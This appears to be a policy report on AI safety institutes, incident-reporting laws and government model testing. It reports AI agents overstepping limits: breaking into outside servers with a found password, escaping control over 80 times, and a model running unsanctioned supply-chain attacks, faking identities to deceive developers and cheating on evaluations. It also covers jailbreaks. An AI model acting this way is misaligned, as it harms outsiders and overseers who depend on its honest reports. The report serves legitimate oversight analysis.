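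Glasswing gives defenders access to Mythos, but it shouldn't count as a safety test. A cyber security centre that uses Mythos to find vulnerabilities in a hospital's software learns a lot about what the model can do. It might also notice the model entering a system without permission. But nobody has asked the centre to look for that, and it may have no way to exchange findings with people who do.

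### Europe, India and China

The EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers under the AI Act, so it depends less on their goodwill than the other bodies do. France and India instead built networks out of existing institutions. France's INESIA, founded in 2025, coordinates state bodies that already worked on computer security and testing. In the same year, India announced its institute as a hub linking universities and other research organisations. This is a cheap way to assemble expertise, but a developer handing over a sensitive model needs a single organisation that can take responsibility for it.

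Poland isn't usually listed among countries with an AI safety institute, but in October 2026 OpenAI agreed to work with the AI safety centre at NASK, a Polish national research institute. According to Reuters, they will explore ways to evaluate models, find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards. Reuters doesn't mention any terms of access.

France has also backed a broader declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reported that Canada had joined, along with other governments and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories support independent testing, early warnings and the ability to shut systems down, subjects largely missing from the memoranda.

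China relies on promises by its own companies. In December 2024 a group of Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through a national industry alliance. The commitments include setting up safety teams and red-teaming their models. As with the Western pledges, the companies largely judge their own compliance. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in early 2025, brings together research institutions and represents the country in talks with foreign institutes, but this role doesn't make it equivalent to AISI in technical work.

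Foreign institutes can examine many Chinese models without permission because the developers publish the weights. The UK AI Security Institute lists assessments of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and one of Kimi K3 done jointly with CAISI. Chinese researchers can't do the same with the leading American models, whose weights are secret. Published weights are a limited substitute for an agreement because they don't include the developer's records of how the model behaved in training or inside the company.

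### Why some institutes see more than others

AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, but it still lost early access to new American models in September 2026. Kelly quotes a senior US official who gave Politico the reason: "they're American companies". AISI's director wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so AISI was not singled out.

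The developers' nationality therefore seems to matter most, at least when the US government gets involved. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian account of reporting in The Telegraph, attributes the US reversal in October to lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister. He confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also reported his warning that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

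Skill and security clearance help an institute get access to models when Washington doesn't object. In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the first Mythos model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI's staff are used to keeping secrets and can return useful findings on a dangerous model within days, which an institute that opened last year can't do, however friendly its government is.

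The newer institutes can offer local knowledge. Safety training that works in English may work less well in Korean or Malay, and a tester in California may not notice. This probably explains why languages come up so often in the Asian agreements. Testing in local languages is real safety work, but a company can benefit from it by showing the institute a finished product.

An institute without legal power over developers has to offer them something in return for their cooperation. Of the bodies in the table, the EU's AI Office has the clearest claim to that power. Even a strong law is easier to enforce against a company with something to lose in the country, so Singapore or Norway, with smaller markets than the EU, would have less leverage.

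### Sharing between governments

A country without access to a model could still learn about it from one that has access, as the United States did in 2024. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an April 2024 agreement to test models jointly, exchange staff, and share research and access to models. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that in June the British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and passed the results to its American counterpart. The American institute didn't sign its own agreement with Anthropic until August.

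The American and British institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In July 2026 they published jointly on Kimi K3, a model for which neither needed the other's help. They may have done more together in private. Their partnership included shared access to models, but the White House still asked American companies not to share theirs with the British.

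Britain has meanwhile signed agreements with countries that have less access than it does:

| Partner | Date | What the institutes or governments are to share | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 25 May 2026 | Information on new capabilities and risks, testing practices, joint research | No provision in the published overview |
| Canada, renewed | 13 October 2026 | Regular exchanges on capabilities and methods; sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels | Coordinated evaluations "explored"; no promise of a model |
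| Norway | 12 November 2026 | Best practice on security and testing, knowledge of capabilities and risks | No provision |

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) noted that Australia was still setting up its institute when it signed with Britain. A new institute may benefit more from AISI's advice on building tests than from a model it isn't ready to handle. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* creates no rights or obligations and makes the work subject to available resources.

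Canada's agreement is the most useful of the three for dealing with misbehaviour. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* reproduces the text, which provides for sensitive reporting through Five Eyes channels. If AISI found that a model tended to break out of its test environment, it could warn the Canadian government without revealing the problem to attackers. None of the three agreements sets a deadline for such a warning. AISI's duty of confidence to the developer could also prevent one, since a company that lets Britain test a model hasn't necessarily agreed to share the results with another country, such as Norway.

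Australia and Canada's agreement of March 2026 sets out procedure more carefully than the British memoranda with developers, which have no comparable timetable. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) gives the two countries 30 days to name the officials responsible and 180 days to agree a work plan. Either can leave with six months' notice. The agreement doesn't authorise the sharing of classified information, so the most worrying findings would have to be shared some other way.

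Many of the institutes also meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began as a network of AI safety institutes and later dropped "safety" from its name. Singapore and Japan produced a joint testing report through the network in February 2025, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*. A larger exercise that July tested agents for risks including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practice. Someone still has to obtain the model for a joint test, but these tests let a small institute take part in work it couldn't do alone, and they expose differences in method that make countries' results hard to compare.

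The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents. If an American developer's agent broke into a server in Shanghai, the server's owner couldn't easily tell whether the agent was misbehaving or the American state was attacking. A quick call might stop the two governments from treating the break-in as a state attack. But Washington can pass on only what it knows, and CAISI's agreements, as far as their terms are public, don't require developers to report incidents. Federal officials might therefore first hear about the agent from Beijing.

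## Laws that make reporting and access compulsory

An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would work better if developers had to report incidents. They already do in the European Union and California, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Of these laws, only the EU's also lets a public authority demand access to a model and take it off the market. The three state laws define an incident so narrowly that a developer could lawfully leave much of the misbehaviour described so far unreported.

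### The AI Act's powers over models

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it fail, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These reports go to the AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance on a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems.

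These duties began on 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) called the year between a grace period in which developers could work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now request documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines through the AI Office.

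The Commission would normally start by requesting documents under Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can ask for source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million. A developer can also be fined for refusing to provide the documents or access to the model. AISI and CAISI have no comparable powers to compel or fine developers.

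However, the Act applies to models that a developer places on the EU market. A company whose unreleased model misbehaves in a Californian data centre can argue that the Act doesn't apply, at least until the model or a product built on it goes on sale in Europe. The developer of the overnight agent that used a haulage firm's servers would probably argue this.

### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Independent experts wrote its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies that sign agree to send the AI Office a report on each covered model around the time of its release. They also agree to bring in outside evaluators, unless they can show that the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified.

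Signatories must examine every covered model for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed among the possible sources, so signatories must look for these tendencies before anything goes wrong. The state laws require companies to describe how they handle such risks but let them choose the method.

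The Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines that depend on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of the company;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment.

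Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) adds that signatories must send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports must include a root-cause analysis and the corrective measures they took. Signatories must also watch news reports and research papers for incidents they may have missed, and give users a clear way to report incidents. Such a channel would be useful to the haulage firm, which might notice the intrusion before the developer did.

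The five-day category matters most for misbehaviour because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It would include an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face if the Act covers the model. Nine hours of access to a haulage firm's servers might not count as "serious". Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticises the Code for leaving the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, which gives developers some leeway in borderline cases.

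The Wikipedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American companies that signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one relevant here. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, which still binds the company. A year later, Meta signed the unenforceable White House Accord.

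### Three state laws with one definition

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's bill was quite different at first. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its entire text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on a version that took much of its wording from California's law and kept several of New York's own provisions. Illinois then adopted substantially the same core requirements in SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

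All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They put most duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers the risk of a model circumventing oversight. It must also describe its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

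Companies wrote such frameworks voluntarily after the Seoul summit, and the state laws make them enforceable. METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, a guide to these laws, says that a developer that breaks a commitment in its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. But because the company writes the framework, it can reduce this risk by committing to less or by wording its commitments vaguely.

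The table gives the rules on reporting incidents.

| Law | Deadline | When it starts to run | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | When the developer learns of its model's involvement | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
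| California, SB 53 | 15 days | On discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | On determining that an incident has occurred, or on learning enough to reasonably believe so | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | On learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

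In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) doesn't define "discovering", so a company could investigate for a month and then claim that it had discovered a critical safety incident only when the investigation ended. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives two starting points joined by "or", so a company could argue for the later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has only the earlier one, so its deadline is the hardest of the three to delay.

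The penalties are small for companies of this size and apply only to large developers. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must also report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a penalty if it doesn't.

Illinois requires more outside checking than the others. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The company may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, though the company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The company must then publish the report with redactions. These rules settle several points that the Accord leaves open. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether a repaired model has stopped misbehaving.

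No state law requires the developer to tell the victim, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. California's emergency office has opened a confidential portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* says both developers and the public can use it. The haulage firm could report the intrusion there if it found out that an AI agent was responsible.

These laws also don't give state officials a direct power to stop a misbehaving model. New York and Illinois come closest, because they bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers ownership and contact details, so a company with a dangerous model could still meet the requirement.

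### Misbehaviour that injures nobody

The state laws require reports of "critical safety incidents", and they use the same four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
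3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The overnight agent fits none of them. It injured nobody, its computing bill was far below $1 billion, and it didn't deceive its developer. It found a password and used it while nobody was looking. All three laws would allow the developer to fix the problem without telling anyone.

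The Hugging Face intrusion is a harder case, because it caused no reported injuries and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion. It would have to qualify under the fourth category. OpenAI, as the developer, would be the first to judge whether the agents deceived it or merely got past its controls, and whether this increased the risk of a catastrophe. The exception for tests probably wouldn't apply, because a test of hacking skill isn't designed to provoke deception, but a company could still honestly conclude that it didn't have to report the intrusion.

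Earlier drafts were broader. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a possible incident. According to *New York's RAISE Act* (Mondaq), the state's original text did the same and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. New York dropped both provisions when it adopted California's wording.

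The older wording in SB 1047 covered only behaviour that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", so it might not have covered the overnight agent either. But an agent that broke into another company's servers would have been much harder to exclude.

The proposed FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would remove the requirement of injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, explains that loss of control of a model, unauthorised access to model weights, and deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls would all be reportable even if nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. This looks like the simplest way to fix the state laws. It would produce more reports, many of them about minor events, so the office receiving them would need people who could tell which ones mattered.

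### Enforcement so far

The Commission made its first reported use of its new powers within weeks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had confirmed that it asked selected developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She said the Commission hadn't asked every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

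The Commission didn't name the recipients. Mondaq's *AI Round-Up August 2026* (2026) says they were reportedly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that one question was what safeguards prevent models from taking unsanctioned actions. So the Commission asked directly about misbehaviour without waiting for a serious incident, which no state office can do under the three American laws. The answers are not public. The Commission appears to have announced no fine or restriction on a frontier model by early December.

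California has used SB 53 less visibly. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* makes the first annual summary due on 1 January 2027, so the public doesn't yet know how many incidents developers have reported under the law.

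California's largest case, against OpenAI, relies on older laws. In August, after the intrusion at Hugging Face, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued on 16 November.

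IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two claims in the state's complaint. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let agents access other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

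The complaint's figure of 80 incidents is an allegation. IBTimes UK reports that it comes from OpenAI, which told the state about more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control in tests. The figure is not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders, and it isn't clear how serious most of the cases were.

Bonta called the intrusion "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" over safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

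If other companies have the same problem, that is a good reason for rules covering all of them, but it isn't a defense against the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safety.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, although it could count violations in other ways. The other remedies could cost OpenAI far more. Bonta wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order to change its practices. That order could cover testing inside the company, for which SB 53 provides only reports and fines. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

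An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the FTC had also opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices without a new AI law, but it appears to have announced no case against a developer over misbehaving models since then.

### The argument for compulsion

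In the findings at the start of SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them reported in a way that was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. It also wanted incident reports to reach the authorities in time for them to respond. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, made a similar case in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. She praised AI's promise in medicine and science and said, "we have a responsibility to confront the catastrophic risks".

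In August 2026, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It proposed that developers should have to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, and meet stronger security requirements throughout development.

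This would cover much of what SB 53's definition leaves out. Monitoring for agents that enter other people's computers might have caught the overnight agent while it was still running. OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane, has also called for mandatory national rules.

OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law requiring such safeguards would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by skipping them. A company's safety staff would also no longer have to answer the argument that rivals aren't taking the same precautions.

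### The arguments against it

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, because start-ups would also have to pay for staff, monitoring and committees. OpenAI made the same argument when it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, writing to Newsom, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

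The existing state laws largely avoid this by reserving most duties and all the main penalties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. New York and Illinois also make those companies pay for running the law. The objection is stronger against OpenAI's proposal if legislators extend compulsory monitoring to smaller developers. But a small company can also train a model that breaks into other people's servers, and a complete exemption would leave that risk uncovered. Kimura himself accepts that the rules might be necessary as well as good for OpenAI.

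Critics say that legislators write rules too slowly for AI, and there is some evidence for this. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until two years after the Act entered into force, and the Code came out more than two months late. Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028. To address this problem, SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's main definitions every year, but the review covers which models and companies count, not what counts as an incident.

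Reporting duties go out of date more slowly than technical standards. A law requiring developers to tell the government within five days if their model attacks someone's computer will still make sense when today's monitoring software is obsolete.

A regulator may not have enough staff who understand the reports it receives. In 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. State emergency offices are used to floods and earthquakes, and SB 53 doesn't require California's office to hire people who can read an agent's logs. These offices could ask CAISI for help, but CAISI is underfunded too. The lack of expertise is a stronger reason to fund regulators properly than to do without them, because a government can't use whatever expertise it has if it receives no reports.

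The most serious objection to compulsory reporting is that people say less when their words can be used against them. The European Commission has tried to reassure companies that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes this position but adds that it remains to be seen whether it will hold in practice.

OpenAI's experience in California has probably made other developers warier of reporting incidents. The company told the attorney general's office about more than 80 incidents, and that number became one of the best-known allegations in the lawsuit. A lawyer at another developer might reasonably advise defining "loss of control" narrowly to keep the count low.

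Legislators can reduce this problem by separating the people who receive reports from those who bring cases. Illinois sends every report to the attorney general, who is also the only official who can seek penalties for failing to report. California sends reports to its emergency office, which may pass them on. Neither state protects a company that reports promptly from having its report used in a lawsuit. Companies would probably disclose more if they had this protection, though it would have to exclude those that were reckless or had misled the public.

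Voluntary reporting doesn't guarantee candour either. A company that fears a lawsuit can simply say nothing if no law requires it to speak.

Developers also object to having different rules in each state. In August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state law by following federal or international frameworks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, says New York's separate standard is in tension with the Trump administration's effort to replace a "fragmented patchwork" with federal legislation.

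The three states define incidents the same way, so a company that met Illinois' deadline for reporting one would generally meet the other two deadlines, and would mainly have to send the report to more addresses. All three also allow a company to follow a federal reporting standard instead, if the state finds it at least as strict as its own.

Congress has not set such a standard. Opponents blocked a federal AI bill on 29 September, the day Trump and the six companies signed the Accord. A national law could leave the public with less than it has now, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

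As written, SB 53 also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If one of CAISI's unpublished testing agreements is a contract and forbids the developer to disclose the test results, the developer could argue that it needn't report them to California.

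## What joint testing by institutes and developers has found

Nearly all published results of government testing come from voluntary agreements, and most come from AISI. Its testers have learned a good deal about how well recent models attack a computer network when told to, but they have published much less on how often models attack something nobody asked them to.

### Early tests and repairs

The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024 showed that two governments could examine an unreleased model together. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described fixes they had made after working with the AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI. These are the clearest public examples of testing agreements changing a product, although the companies chose which fixes to describe. AISI described its work as finding vulnerabilities and strengthening safeguards, which helps more against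 people misusing a model than against a model that misbehaves.

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of testing, suggests how far safeguards had improved. AISI's testers still found a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, in every system they tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But finding one took several hours on a newer model, compared with minutes on its predecessor. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the improvement at roughly 40-fold. The extra time would deter a casual user, but probably not a determined attacker.

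AISI attributed the differences between companies to how much effort and money each had put into its defences. Its testing may have prompted some of that effort, but the companies also had commercial reasons to make it, and the published figures don't show how much was due to the testing.

### Attacks that the testers ordered

AISI measures hacking skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Testers give an agent an objective and record how far it gets. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to finish them.

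AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's multi-step network attack test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. AISI had explicitly told the model to attack, given it network access, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

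*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's results from a month later, when a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, double the earlier version's result. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because with so few attempts, two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which is stronger evidence because no model had done so before.

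In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

| Model | Range | Attempts in which it finished | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
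| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Weak; no active defenders |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | Weak; no active defenders |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Weak; no active defenders |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Hardened; automated protection only |
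| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run | Hardened; automated protection only |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Hardened; automated protection only |

The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats from AISI, including that it had disabled the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and that no security staff, human or AI, responded to the attack. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines in front of them. This made the task easier than AISI intended, though it is hard to say by how much.

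Other conditions worked against the models, and AISI says better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

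AISI had told these models to break in, so the results measure skill rather than misbehaviour. That skill would still matter if a model did misbehave. The overnight agent needed a password that someone had left where it could find it, and a model that can solve Zero Energy might not need one.

CAISI appears less often in the work published in 2026. It and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. AISI separately measured the gap for two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, an open model similar to a closed model released in April will be available for anyone to download between August and November.

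When a model scores high on a cyber range, its developer can limit who gets the model and add safeguards. It can't fix the result as it would fix a jailbreak, because the same skill helps defenders find flaws in their own systems. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations when AISI published its results.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September 2026, measured misbehaviour more directly. Testers gave a pre-release version of the model a security task in a simulation that also contained software outside the permitted scope. They switched off the classifiers, which are separate filters that normally block cyber attacks.

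GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other people will use. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

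Unlike The Last Ones, this test counted supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked the model to carry out. A highly skilled and perfectly obedient model would therefore score zero on it, even though it would finish The Last Ones every time.

The score still depends partly on skill because it counts only completed attacks. GPT-5.5's zero could partly reflect a lack of ability, and some of the rise from one model to the next may be due to newer models succeeding more often rather than trying more often. However, AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general, not just complete attacks, at a higher rate than either older model.

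Unclear instructions might also explain some of this behaviour. OpenAI pointed out that in AISI's July tests, when agents acted against real people and organisations, the testers had not explicitly told them how they could use the open internet. In the September test, AISI also tried stricter wording that limited the permitted targets to a list of local systems. Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only "occasionally", so the clearer wording seems to have reduced the attacks without stopping them. The 29.2 per cent therefore shouldn't be read as the rate at which Astra defied an explicit prohibition.

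Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, but companies run agents overnight so that nobody has to be there to answer.

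OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Another test gave models an impossible or corrupted task to see whether they would exceed their scope or stop and ask for help. Sol exceeded its scope in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, which noted that OpenAI had designed, run and reported the test itself.

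Both sets of results could be right. OpenAI built the impossible-task test after its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, when it had good reason to train its next model against that kind of failure. AISI tested Astra in a different situation and found a different failure. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

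The disagreement is a good reason to let outsiders choose their own scenarios, since a developer is likely to test for problems it has already worked on. AISI has the same weakness to a lesser degree. It considers earlier incidents a valuable guide to what to test for, but says that spotting failures no previous model has shown remains an "urgent and open technical question".

The software security company Socket reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI published the independent findings in the system card but left them out of its launch announcement. A customer who read only the announcement would have seen the company's favourable results but not the government's unfavourable ones.

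The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s other work on misbehaviour includes alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, published in November 2025. In April 2026 it updated its method for testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In July it reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that cheats reaches the answer by a route the testers didn't intend, which makes its score a less reliable measure of skill and is itself minor misbehaviour.

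### Has a finding ever delayed a release?

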